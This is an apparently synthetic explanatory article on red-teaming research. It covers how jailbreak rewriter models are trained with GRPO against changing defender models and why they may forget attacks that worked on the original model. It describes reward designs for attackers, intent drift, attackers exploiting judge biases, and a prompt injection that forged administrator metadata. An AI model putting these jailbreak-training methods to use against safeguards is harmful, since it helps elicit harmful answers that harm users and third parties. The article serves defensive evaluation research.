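# Adversary Overfitting in Jailbreak Rewriters Trained Against an Evolving Defence

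## What is a jailbreak rewriter, and how is it trained against a changing defence?

A jailbreak rewriter is a language model that rewords a harmful request so that another model, the target, will answer it. Companies train their chatbots to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is any input that gets past that training. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points before someone else does, build rewriters because a model can generate thousands of attacks. The attacks show how well the target resists jailbreaks, and they are also good training data for a more resistant version.

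Once the tougher version exists, the rewriter can train against it, and the process can repeat for any number of rounds. The rewriter is the attacker, and the model or system it tries to get past is the defender. The risk is that the attacker specialises on the latest defender and loses attacks that worked on the original. This would be adversary overfitting, in which the attacker's success rises against the current defence but falls against others, including the original.

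*Rewrite to Jailbreak* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces R2J, a simple rewriter that changes only the wording of a request. Many other attacks add a role-play scenario or a string of nonsense characters, both of which a filter can learn to spot. In R2J, the attacker, a Llama-3-8B model, rewrites each request and the target answers it. An evaluator such as GPT-3.5 then gives up to five points for how harmful the answer is and up to five for how close the rewrite stays to the original. The best-scoring attempts become training data for the next version of the attacker, while the target stays the same. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the unaltered requests succeeded 0.38% of the time (two requests) on both GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat. Rewriting raised the success rates to 86.5% and 75.4% respectively.

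Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. An ASR depends on how success is judged and how many tries the attacker gets. Huang and colleagues used a fairly crude test, searching the answers for keywords from a fixed list. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn in *CHASE* that yes-or-no scoring overstates attacks because it gives full credit to answers that appear to comply but contain nothing useful. The number of tries can matter even more. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) ran ten multi-turn attack strategies for each of 158 harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of the requests, but only 50.7% of the individual attempts worked. The first figure is an ASR@10, where ASR@k is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

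The idea of using one model to attack another goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues had one language model write test cases for a second. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces the methods that followed, from searches for adversarial suffixes to attackers that refine a prompt by repeatedly querying the target, and then to attackers that plan across a whole conversation. In nearly all of this work, the defender was fixed or updated only occasionally. Co-training, which updates the attacker and defender against each other, either in turn or together, became common in 2025 and 2026. Self-RedTeam (2025) used one model for both roles, while MAGIC and CHASE used two separate models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained OpenAI's attacker against a population of defenders.

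### One round of co-training

MAGIC makes a good worked example because Wen and colleagues publish the full loop and its settings. Both models start as ordinary open instruction-following models from the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 families. The attacker needs some schooling first, since an off-the-shelf model mostly refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on rewrites in 20 styles, among them slang, role play, appeals to authority and translation, with written-out reasoning that leads from each request to its rewrite. The defender gets no preparation at all. A round then goes like this:

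1. The training program draws a batch of requests from a pool of 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless ones. The harmless ones keep the defender from learning to refuse everything.
2. The attacker reasons in private and then writes its rewrite. While the attacker is the one learning, it writes four rewrites of each request.
3. The defender sees only the rewrite and answers it.
4. The judge, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard, labels the answer safe or unsafe and notes whether it is a refusal.
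5. The program turns the labels into rewards. On a harmful request the defender gets +1 for a safe answer or −1 for an unsafe one, plus 0.5 for refusing or minus 0.5 for not refusing. The attacker gets the negative of that total, plus 0.5 if its output follows the required format. So a successful jailbreak pays the attacker 2, and a refusal costs it 1.
6. The attacker's weights move towards the rewrites that did better than the others for the same request.
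7. The roles swap. The attacker freezes and writes one rewrite per request, the defender answers each rewrite four times, and the defender's weights move towards its better answers.

The attacker and defender take turns training, switching every 15 steps, and the defender goes first. During each of its turns, the attacker trains against one frozen version of the defender. The defender then changes, and the published algorithm never brings back an earlier version.

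### The group-relative update

Steps 6 and 7 both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, credit to DeepSeekMath, a paper on training models to do mathematics. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO skips that network: it samples several attempts at the same request and compares each one with the group's average. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a rewrite i with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

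$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes every token of that rewrite more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Papers differ on the constant. *AgentMath* (2025) has it as above, Rane and colleagues divide by whichever is larger, the standard deviation or δ, and Wen and colleagues print the formula with no constant. It only matters when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

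Suppose the attacker writes 16 rewrites of one request and 2 of them succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.331. Each successful rewrite gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed one gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. (With the sample standard deviation, these would be +2.56 and −0.37.) If only one rewrite had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, so the rarer a success is within its group, the more strongly the update reinforces it.

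If all 16 rewrites succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the request provides no training signal for the attacker. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of success, a group of 16 contains no successes 44% of the time. For a group of 4, the size used in MAGIC, the figure is 81%. At a 1% chance, the figures rise to 85% and 96%. A tougher defender therefore reduces the number of requests that provide a training signal.

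Markasserithodi and colleagues had this problem when training a defender. Their model refused nearly every plain harmful request and complied with nearly every rewrite, so most GRPO groups carried almost no signal. GRPO still raised its refusals of the rewrites from 0% to 48%, more than so weak a signal would suggest. To raise the rate further, they needed a second stage, in which they sampled many answers, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on those.

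The formula usually comes with two limits on how much training changes the model. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once an update has moved it by a set fraction. The KL term penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself. Wen and colleagues set the KL term to zero, so nothing in the loss keeps their attacker close to the rewriter it started as.

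### Keeping the original request intact

A rewriter rewarded only for avoiding refusals can succeed by turning a dangerous request into a harmless one on the same topic, which the target will answer. This is intent drift, and a reward that doesn't account for it will train the rewriter to produce harmless requests instead of jailbreaks.

The CHASE reward multiplies two scores:

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}, \qquad S_{\text{bypass}} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

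Here r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, while s and c, both between 0 and 1, rate how specific and how convincing the answer is. The intent score, also between 0 and 1, comes from a separate judge model that compares the defender's answer with the original request. The judge does not see the rewrite, so the rewrite can differ in style from the original request as long as the answer still provides what was requested. The bypass and intent scores are multiplied because adding them would let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. An answer with a bypass score of 0.8 and an intent score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.08, whereas averaging the two would give 0.45.

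All of this depends on the intent judge. On 100 prompt-response pairs, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of three human raters' scores. That is a decent correlation, but the raters were co-authors, and two of the three pairs of raters agreed only moderately.

Other projects put the same check in different places. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), a rewrite that leaves the topic gets no reward, however the target responds. The reward in *SEMA* (2026) combines the answer's fit to the original intent with its risk and level of detail. R2J uses its similarity score for this check.

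MAGIC's reward has no intent term, only a line in the attacker's instructions telling it to stay on topic, and the published reward weights suggest that this is a gap. If a rewrite drifts to a harmless topic and gets a safe, helpful answer, the defender earns +1 for safety and −0.5 for failing to refuse, which leaves the attacker with 0 after the format bonus. A faithful rewrite that is refused gets −1. In a group with three refused rewrites, the drifted rewrite has an advantage of +1.73. A real jailbreak in its place would have the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in reward size. This result is calculated from the reward; Wen and colleagues do not report such a failure, and the attacker's initial fine-tuning may well keep it on topic. Still, a rising reward in such a system is weak evidence of better jailbreaks.

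### Hardened and default configurations

The default configuration is the defender before any hardening, with its original weights, its original system prompt and no added filter. A hardened configuration changes at least one of these three things. Even the default configuration has some defences, since only two of 520 plain AdvBench requests succeeded against it.

Co-training changes the defender's weights. Wen and colleagues used it to cut the attack success rate (ASR) against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildGuardTest, a fixed set of adversarial prompts, from 36.5% to 2.3%. Their defender kept its default system prompt throughout, so the whole gain came from the new weights. Tightening the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation, takes minutes and leaves the weights unchanged. An added filter checks the model's input, its output, or both. In Self-Eval, one of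 the filters that Wen and colleagues tested, the model rereads its own answer and blocks it if it looks harmful.

The ranking of these defences depends on the attack. Against PAIR, which revises its prompt after each refusal, the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 44.4% in the default configuration, 37.2% with the Self-Eval filter and 25.3% after co-training. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, the ASR was 75.0% by default, 89.1% with Self-Eval and 54.7% after co-training. Self-Eval can only block answers, so it cannot make a given attack work better. The 89.1% presumably reflects differences in how the attack adapted from one run to the next.

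Telling whether the defence or the target model stopped an attack also takes some care. Shen and colleagues ran thirty rounds with a deliberately minimal defence, which got a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the target model refused all thirty attacks on its own.

The default configuration still matters once a harder one exists, partly because people keep running it. An open-weight model does not update itself after someone downloads it, and hardening can make a model less helpful, which an operator may not accept. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it complied with only 44% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which tests whether models refuse things that merely sound dangerous. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. We can only guess how many deployments keep the default, but probably more than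 a few do. An attacker that has become less effective against the default is a worse guide to the risk those systems face.

The default model is also the only opponent that doesn't change, so it is the natural one to measure the attacker against. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three rounds of co-training, in which their attacker's ASR rose from 0.51 to 0.62 to 0.76, while its StrongREJECT score, which also accounts for the quality of the answers, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 to 0.22. They attribute the fall to a stronger defender, which is plausible, but a weakening attacker would produce the same fall. Scores against an opponent that changes every round cannot separate the two explanations, but testing each checkpoint (saved copy) of the attacker against the same default model could.

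## Why would training against a hardened model make the attacker worse against the original?

In co-training, the attacker is rewarded for success only against the current defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders in turn with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). While the attacker learns, they freeze the defender and score the attacker on how fully the frozen model's answers meet the harmful objective. A second reward covers the quality of the attacker's prompt, but success against any other defender is not rewarded. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) uses a simpler reward of 1 if the judge counts the attack as a success against the current defender and 0 otherwise.

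The attacker loses its old attacks because the updates that make new ones more likely also make the old ones less likely. A lack of reward alone wouldn't necessarily remove them, since weights don't decay on their own.

### A game with two attacks

As an invented example, suppose an attacker can use two types of attack, X and Y. X succeeds 80% of the time against the default configuration and 5% against the hardened one. Y succeeds 10% of the time against the default and 60% against the hardened one. If training moves the attacker entirely from X to Y, its success rate rises from 5% to 60% against the hardened model and falls from 80% to 10% against the default. The training reward reflects only the rise, because it is measured against the hardened model.

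The move happens gradually, and the attacker uses a mixture along the way:

| Share of rewrites that use X | ASR, default | ASR, hardened | Groups of 16 with at least one X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 54.5% | 81% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 59.5% | 15% |

Suppose the attacker has trained against the default and uses X 95% of the time when the hardened model is introduced. A typical group of 16 rewrites contains 15 Xs and one Y. If the Y succeeds and all the Xs fail, the Y gets an advantage of +3.87 and each X gets −0.26. The Xs' advantages total −3.87 because the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

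In many other groups, one X will succeed and everything else will fail. That X also gets +3.87, but the 14 failed Xs in its group cancel nearly all of it, leaving the Xs with a combined gain of only 0.26. The Xs therefore lose much more when a Y succeeds than they gain when one of them does.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, describe this kind of training with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. With success rates as the scores, and without their term for entropy, it gives

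$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_X}{p_Y} = s_X - s_Y$$

where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the shares of the two attacks and $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are their success rates against the current defender. Against the default the right-hand side is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70, so X spreads. Against the hardened model it is 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55, so Y does. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed but not the direction. X's 80% success rate against the default has dropped out of the calculation altogether.

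Much smaller gaps seem to be enough in practice. Tava co-trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with a small defender and tracked the most common four-word opening among the attacks. In iterations 9 to 14, attacks with that opening had average advantages between +0.07 and +0.28. From iteration 17 their average was near zero, while attacks without it averaged −0.12 to −0.18 through iteration 21. In the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of attacks used this opening. Late in the run, attacks without it still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks with it. This is a correlation from a single run, and Tava did not measure how each update changed the probability of a given attack, but it is the pattern expected from the game.

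The attacker can narrow in this way even when the defender doesn't change. In a second run, Tava kept the defender in its default configuration throughout, and the attacker still lost about half its variety, sooner than in the co-trained run. Its success rate against the default rose from 4% to 67%. Narrowing lowers the attacker's score against the default only if it narrows onto attacks that work badly against that configuration.

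### Why X is slow to return

Once X is down to 1% of rewrites, only 15% of groups of 16 contain one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse the same problem in models trained on mathematics, where several different solutions can be correct. The expected contribution of a correct solution y to the update is

$$A^{+} \cdot K \cdot \pi(y) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

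where $A^{+}$ is the advantage of a correct answer, K is the group size and π(y) is the model's current probability of writing y. Halving the probability of a solution therefore halves the expected number of times that training can reinforce it. Far below a probability of 1/K, which is about 6% for groups of 16, they conclude that a solution gets almost no signal and "cannot recover".

Suppose the default model comes back as the opponent when X is at 1%. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability that a group produces an update but contains no success of some rare type:

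$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Here N is the group size, μ is the chance that a rewrite succeeds, and τ is the chance that it is a success of the rare type. In the game, μ is 0.107 and τ is 0.008, so in 72% of groups the only successes are Ys, even though X is now eight times as good. Another 16% of groups contain no successes and produce no update. A successful X can be reinforced in the remaining 12%.

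"Cannot recover" is too strong for most real training runs, because the average update still favours X and a run doesn't depend on one group. Tava's attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 requests in every iteration, or 1,536 in total. At a 1% share, about 15 of those would be Xs, and what the attacker learns from them can carry over to other requests because the same weights handle all of them. But at a 0.01% share, 86% of iterations would contain no X.

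The theories also predict different speeds. In the replicator equation, the log-ratio moves at the same pace whatever the shares are, which would make returning to X as easy as leaving it. The update rule that Plyusov and colleagues use includes the current probability as an extra factor. With two attack types, the log-ratio then moves in proportion to $p_X p_Y$, about 25 times more slowly at a 1% share than at an even split. Neither is an exact model of a neural network, and experiments will have to settle how long a rewriter takes to relearn an old attack.

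The limited evidence comes mostly from mathematics and favours the slow version. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compares the probabilities of correct solutions to 800 training problems before and after GRPO, and finds that the rarest almost never became more likely. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a model choosing among 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions. Very small groups caused less of this concentration because they often produced no update, and very large ones because they sampled nearly everything, so a larger group isn't automatically safer. X is at a greater disadvantage than the neglected solutions in these studies, which were as correct as the popular ones, because it mostly fails against the model the attacker is training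 against.

### Why a drift penalty doesn't protect X

The KL penalty keeps the attacker close to a reference model, so how well it prevents forgetting depends heavily on which model is the reference. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Tava both use the base model, meaning the attacker before any of this training. If the attacker discovered X in round two, the base model would assign X very little probability, so the penalty would do little to preserve it.

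The equations in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show how much protection this gives. Reward and penalty balance when

$$\log\frac{p_X}{p_Y} = \log\frac{b_X}{b_Y} + \frac{s_X - s_Y}{\beta}$$

where $b_X$ and $b_Y$ are the base model's probabilities of writing each attack and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the gap of −0.55 against the hardened model makes the odds of X over Y about 245 times lower than they were in the base model. A larger β would soften this, but it would also hold the attacker back from learning anything new. And X's only protection is $b_X$. An attack that the base model wrote readily gets some help from the penalty, while one that the attacker learned later gets very little. The penalty may even pull the attacker away from it.

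Learned attacks do seem to be unlikely under the base model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which introduced Self-RedTeam, reports that the base model has a much higher perplexity on a trained attacker's prompts than on prompts the base model wrote itself. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model.) The paper presents this as evidence that the attacks are new. The higher perplexity also means that a penalty tied to the base model would do little to preserve these attacks.

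Clipping doesn't protect X either, because it limits each update but not the combined effect of many. Ten successive cuts of 20% leave a token with 11% of its original probability. A penalty tied to a later checkpoint that had already learned X would protect X better, but it would slow the move to Y.

### Earlier cases of forgetting and cycling

*How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) defines catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, as forgetting a previously learned task while learning a new one. Researchers have known since 1989 that this can happen in neural networks. It happens because the same weights serve both tasks.

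In the X/Y game, X keeps its 80% success rate against the default and the attacker merely stops choosing it. A real network can also get worse at writing X, as the weights that produced good Xs change to produce good Ys. Both would lower the default ASR, but if the attacker has only stopped choosing X, an instruction to use it might immediately restore the old success rate.

Competitive coevolution, where programmers evolve two populations of programs or strategies against each other, can run into a different problem. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) used three simple number games to study intransitive superiority, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population can then improve at every step against its current opponents and still end up back where it started. Watson and Pollack distinguish perceived performance,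 measured against the current opponents, from performance on an external measure. In co-training, the attacker's reward measures perceived performance, and its ASR against the default model is an external measure.

The X/Y game will cycle if the defender forgets too. Suppose the next round of hardening cuts Y to 5% but lets X back up to 70%. The attacker returns to X, and its ASR against the default goes from 80% to 10% and back towards 80%. A single measurement at the low point would look like a permanent loss, and one at either high point would miss the drop.

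Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the closest precedent. In a GAN, a generator that produces fake images or other data and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones train against each other. *Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes how a GAN that continues training only on data from a new source quickly forgets the old one. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that ordinary GAN training has the same structure even when the real data stay fixed, because the discriminator sees samples only from the current generator. Each new generator is in effect a new task, and the discriminator can forget how to spot the output of earlier ones. An attacker that trains only against the current defender can likewise forget how to beat earlier ones, including the original.

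*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) found that a discriminator's accuracy on the previous generator's samples dropped steeply after fine-tuning on a new generator's samples. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, made the drop smaller but did not remove it. The discriminator was trained on one fixed dataset after another, unlike in normal GAN training, so the experiment shows that forgetting can happen but is weaker evidence of how severe it is in ordinary use.

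### When no loss need follow

Everything in the game depends on Y working better against the hardened model than against the default. That is an odd property for an attack to have, since the point of hardening is to make attacks work less well. Write d(a) and h(a) for the success rates of an attack a against the default and the hardened model, and p(a) for how often the attacker uses it. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{default}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{hardened}} = \sum_a p(a)\,\bigl(d(a) - h(a)\bigr)$$

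If every attack works at least as well on the default model as on the hardened one, no term in the sum is negative, so whatever the attacker learns, its default ASR cannot be below its hardened ASR.

The attacker's ASR against the default model can still fall from its earlier level. Suppose Y succeeds 60% of the time against both models and X is as before. An attacker that moves from X to Y rises from 5% to 60% against the hardened model and falls from 80% to 60% against the default. This is still adversary overfitting, but it is much milder than the fall to 10%, and the attacker's ASR against the default model can't drop below its ASR against the hardened one. If Y instead succeeded 90% of the time against the default, the attacker would improve against both.

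Wallace and colleagues have some evidence for this happier case. They replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. In their smaller self-play experiments, simple attacks appeared first, and more complex ones emerged only after the defender had learned to resist the simple ones. If the later attacks are simply stronger, the attacker loses little by abandoning the old ones.

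Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and found that the attacks for one defender did not always transfer to the other eight. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend training against a relatively strong defender because, in their experience, the attacks then transfer better, yet their own single-turn attacks did worse on weaker-looking targets. A 14-billion-parameter attacker trained against GPT-4.1 succeeded on 79.5% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, when it attacked GPT-4.1, and on 61.0% to 68.5% when it attacked three small open models. These comparisons are between different models, which have far less in common than a default model and its own hardened version.

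### Which kinds of hardening break the condition

The condition still holds if a filter only blocks prompts, because blocking cannot make an attack work better. It may not hold if the filter rewrites them, because the rewritten prompt might succeed where the attacker's own prompt failed.

Extra rules in a system prompt are riskier, because an attacker may be able to exploit the rules themselves. Suppose an operator forbids a subject except to one group of authorised users. An attacker could falsely claim to belong to that group, but the same claim might achieve little against the default model, which has no such exception. Wallace and colleagues describe a related case, in which GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran a vending machine to change its prices by forging metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that an attacker can exploit a rule about whom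 to trust by faking a message from a trusted source. However, the attack was a prompt injection, which plants instructions for a model to follow, and there was no comparison with an agent that had no concept of an administrator.

Retraining the weights is the hardest case to reason about, because it can change the model's response to any prompt. On average, it seems to help against every kind of attack that researchers try. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a co-trained Qwen2.5-7B defender on four sets of adversarial prompts, and the ASR fell on all of them, from 85.9% to 21.2% on one and from 39.3% to 24.0% on another. But these are averages over prompts that nobody had tuned to the hardened model. Co-training rewards the defender for answering harmless requests helpfully as well as for resisting harmful ones, so the defender could easily become more willing to answer a few harmful requests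 that look harmless. If it does, the attacker's training will favour those requests, and the attacker may use them far more often than one would expect from any benchmark.

The evidence is too limited to support a firm expectation. The condition probably holds for blocking filters, but it is uncertain whether it holds for anything else.

### Other reasons for a low default score

An attacker can do badly against the default model without having specialised on the hardened one. For example, its prompts may drift from the original intent if a lenient judge rewards them anyway. A stricter judge would then find fewer successes against the default model, but it would also find that the attacker had never really improved against the hardened one. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against this drift by rewarding prompts that stay faithful to the objective. They also give no reward to a prompt whose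 formatting suggests that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself, which they describe as a common failure in multi-turn training.

The attacker might also exploit the judge. If the judge tends to mistake a certain style of answer for a harmful one, and the hardened defender often writes in that style, the attacker will learn to elicit it. The same prompts will score poorly against a default model that answers differently. Tava relied on a single classifier and had no human check its decisions, so some of the winning attacks' advantage could come from the judge's biases. Wallace and colleagues added filters for one such loophole, rejecting attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it, since the answer gives the user nothing new.

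Unstable updates can damage an attacker's performance against every defender. In Tava's runs, the average KL divergence from the base model was usually below 3, but it reached 192 and 2,562 in the first two updates of the run with a frozen defender. The co-trained run had the same settings up to that point, yet its divergence in the first update was only 2.23. Because identical set-ups varied this much, a drop in performance in one run could be due to chance. The earlier AdvGame project found GRPO too unstable for co-training and used another method, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues had stable runs with three random seeds.

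Finally, the attacker may never have been good against the default. Before training, Tava's attacker succeeded on its first attempt for only one of 26 test requests, and in the co-trained run it had two iterations against the default before the defender changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start from scratch, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first. MAGIC trains the defender first, so the defender has already changed from the default when the attacker starts learning. A low default ASR at the end of such a run indicates forgetting only if it was higher at an earlier checkpoint.

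## How does a transfer test show that an attacker has forgotten?

A training curve shows how well each attacker does against the defender from the same round. It is ambiguous in the same way as the CHASE scores, because a fall can mean a stronger defender or a weaker attacker.

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, report a curve like this. They harden AI agents against prompt injections hidden in files, web pages or other content the agent reads. This differs from jailbreaking, but the training loop is much the same. The attacker searches a tree of possible attacks, using the language model GLM-5.2 to propose new ones, and the defender then trains on the results. Over ten rounds the ASR fell from 29.4% to 3.2%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of a better defender.

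They also ran the loop with one side frozen. Against a frozen defender, the attacker's ASR rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the search can find better attacks when its target stays the same. For the frozen attacker, they replaced the search with the fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. The ASR fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and later reached zero, so the defender can learn quickly. A stronger defender is therefore the likelier explanation of the main curve. But neither run measured how the main run's attacker would have done against the original agent by round nine, and its ASR there could have been 66% or 10%.

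Yang and colleagues report no such test, although their algorithm saves the attacks from every round and the original agent is an ordinary open model. Their closest test is the reverse. They try attacks found against the frozen defender on the hardened one, which measures the defender rather than the attacker.

The missing test matters even for an attacker whose language model never changes, because the search chooses branches partly by their success rate over all rounds so far. If a branch worked in 8 of its first 10 trials and then failed 30 times in a row, its success rate would drop from 0.8 to 0.2. The search would then turn to other branches, even if this one still worked well on the original agent.

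Researchers who evolve competing robots ran into the same ambiguity long ago. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated predators and prey for 150,000 generations. The predators' scores against current prey declined over the run, even though the predators had improved. The final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, compared with 0.25 against prey of their own generation. Later predators also did better than early ones against the final prey, at least up to generation 80,000.

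### The cross-play matrix

Simione and Nolfi tested robots from every 10,000th generation against opponents from earlier and later generations. For jailbreak rewriters, the equivalent is a cross-play matrix. Its entry S(i, j) is the ASR of attacker checkpoint A*i* against defender checkpoint D*j*, where D0 is the default configuration. In the invented example below, A0 was trained against D0, A1 is A0 after further training against D1, and A2 is A1 after further training against D2.

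| | D0 (default) | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | .80 | .20 | .10 |
| A1 | .55 | .60 | .20 |
| A2 | .25 | .50 | .55 |

The diagonal in this example, .80, .60 and .55, is what a training curve would show at the end of each round. Each column keeps the defender fixed, so the fall from .80 to .25 in the D0 column must come from the attacker getting worse against the default defender. A0's fall from .80 to .10 must come from the defender's hardening, since the attacker is the same across the row.

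A2 does better against D2 than against the default, so at least some of its attacks must work better on the hardened model.

Here is a matrix with the same diagonal and no forgetting:

| | D0 (default) | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | .80 | .20 | .10 |
| A1 | .82 | .60 | .25 |
| A2 | .85 | .75 | .55 |

The two runs' training curves look the same, but in the second run each new attacker does at least as well as the previous one against every defender.

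Adversary overfitting also requires a gain against the current defender. In the first matrix, A2 scores .35 higher than A1 against D2 and .30 lower against D0. If A2 had scored lower than A1 in all three columns, the likelier cause would be general damage, such as from an unstable update.

Averaging each row into a single score can hide the loss. In the first matrix, A2 averages .43 and A0 averages .37, so A2 looks like the better attacker even though it has lost most of its success against the default. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) similarly criticizes tournaments that count how many opponents a strategy beats without recording which ones.

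Filling the full matrix for 25 attacker checkpoints and 13 defenders, with 100 requests and 8 attempts at each request, takes 260,000 defender answers. The D0 column alone takes 20,000 and is enough to detect forgetting against the default defender. Tava (2026) does roughly this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, scoring every attacker checkpoint on the frozen original defender. If a rewriter writes its attacks before seeing any answers, the tester can generate each attack once and replay it on every defender. An attacker that adapts during a conversation has to start again for each defender.

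If the hardening is only a filter that blocks prompts, filling in the D0 column takes almost no extra work. In the arena that Shen and colleagues built, the target model still answers every attack that the defence blocks. The judge scores that answer, but the attacker never receives it. Each round therefore measures how the attack would have done without the filter. This doesn't work when the hardening has changed the target's weights, because the original model no longer runs in each round.

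It is useful to add columns for defenders from a separate training run. Simione and Nolfi recommend using opponents from other runs as a validation set, since the attacker has never met them or their ancestors. If A2 scored .55 against D2 but only .20 against an equally hardened model from another run, it would have specialised on D2's quirks, whether or not its score against the default had fallen.

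### The forgetting score

The matrix and the score that goes with it both have precedents in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) uses a matrix of accuracies on each task after training on each task. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as the best earlier result on a task minus the present one. For attacker *k* and defender *j* this becomes

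$$F_j(k) = \max_{l<k} S(l,j) - S(k,j)$$

In the first matrix, A2's forgetting on the default is .80 − .25 = .55, and on D1 it is .60 − .50 = .10. In the second matrix, the corresponding scores are −.03 and −.15. A negative score means the attacker is doing better than it ever did before.

Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier result because a model can keep improving at a task after it has moved to another. In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after training on that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of the next three. The drop is 0.3 from the peak, but only 0.2 from the end of training on the first task. A rewriter could easily improve in the same way, since some of what it learns in its first rounds against a hardened model should also work on the default.

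A drawback of using the maximum is that it favours lucky measurements. If ten earlier checkpoints all have a true ASR of 50%, and each is measured with an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest of the ten measurements will be nearly 58% on average. An eleventh attacker that is just as good will then appear to have lost about 8 points through forgetting. To avoid this, the tester can pick the best checkpoint on one set of requests and measure the loss on another.

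An attacker that learned nothing would also show low forgetting, and one whose weights never changed would score zero. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also report intransigence, which is how much worse the model does on a new task than a reference model trained on all the data at once. If a reference attacker trained on all three defenders scored .70 against D2, A2's intransigence there would be .15.

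### An attacker that never meets the hardened model

A high forgetting score shows that the attacker got worse against the default, but not that the changing defender caused this. An unstable update or a flawed judge could have the same effect. The most informative control is a second attacker that trains only against the default, with the same settings and compute.

Suppose the co-trained attacker goes from .80 to .25, as in the first matrix. If the control ends at .78, the changing defender accounts for nearly all of the loss. If the control ends at .30, a long training run would have caused most of the loss even without a changing defender. If the control ends at .95, the gap between the two attackers is .70, of which .55 is what the co-trained attacker forgot and .15 is improvement it missed by training against a changing defender. A paper that reports only the final gap doesn't separate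 forgetting from missed improvement.

The natural control is a copy of the attacker made when co-training begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues already train their attacker alone against a frozen defender before starting co-training. One copy could continue training against the frozen defender while the other enters co-training, and both would start from the same weights. Tava's frozen-defender run and the one in *CODEL* are controls of this type.

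Equal compute is hard to arrange because GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every attack succeeds. An attacker that has nearly mastered the default may therefore learn from only a few of its groups, while the co-trained attacker learns from most of its own. It helps to report both how many attacks each attacker wrote and how many groups produced an update.

### Using the same judge and requests

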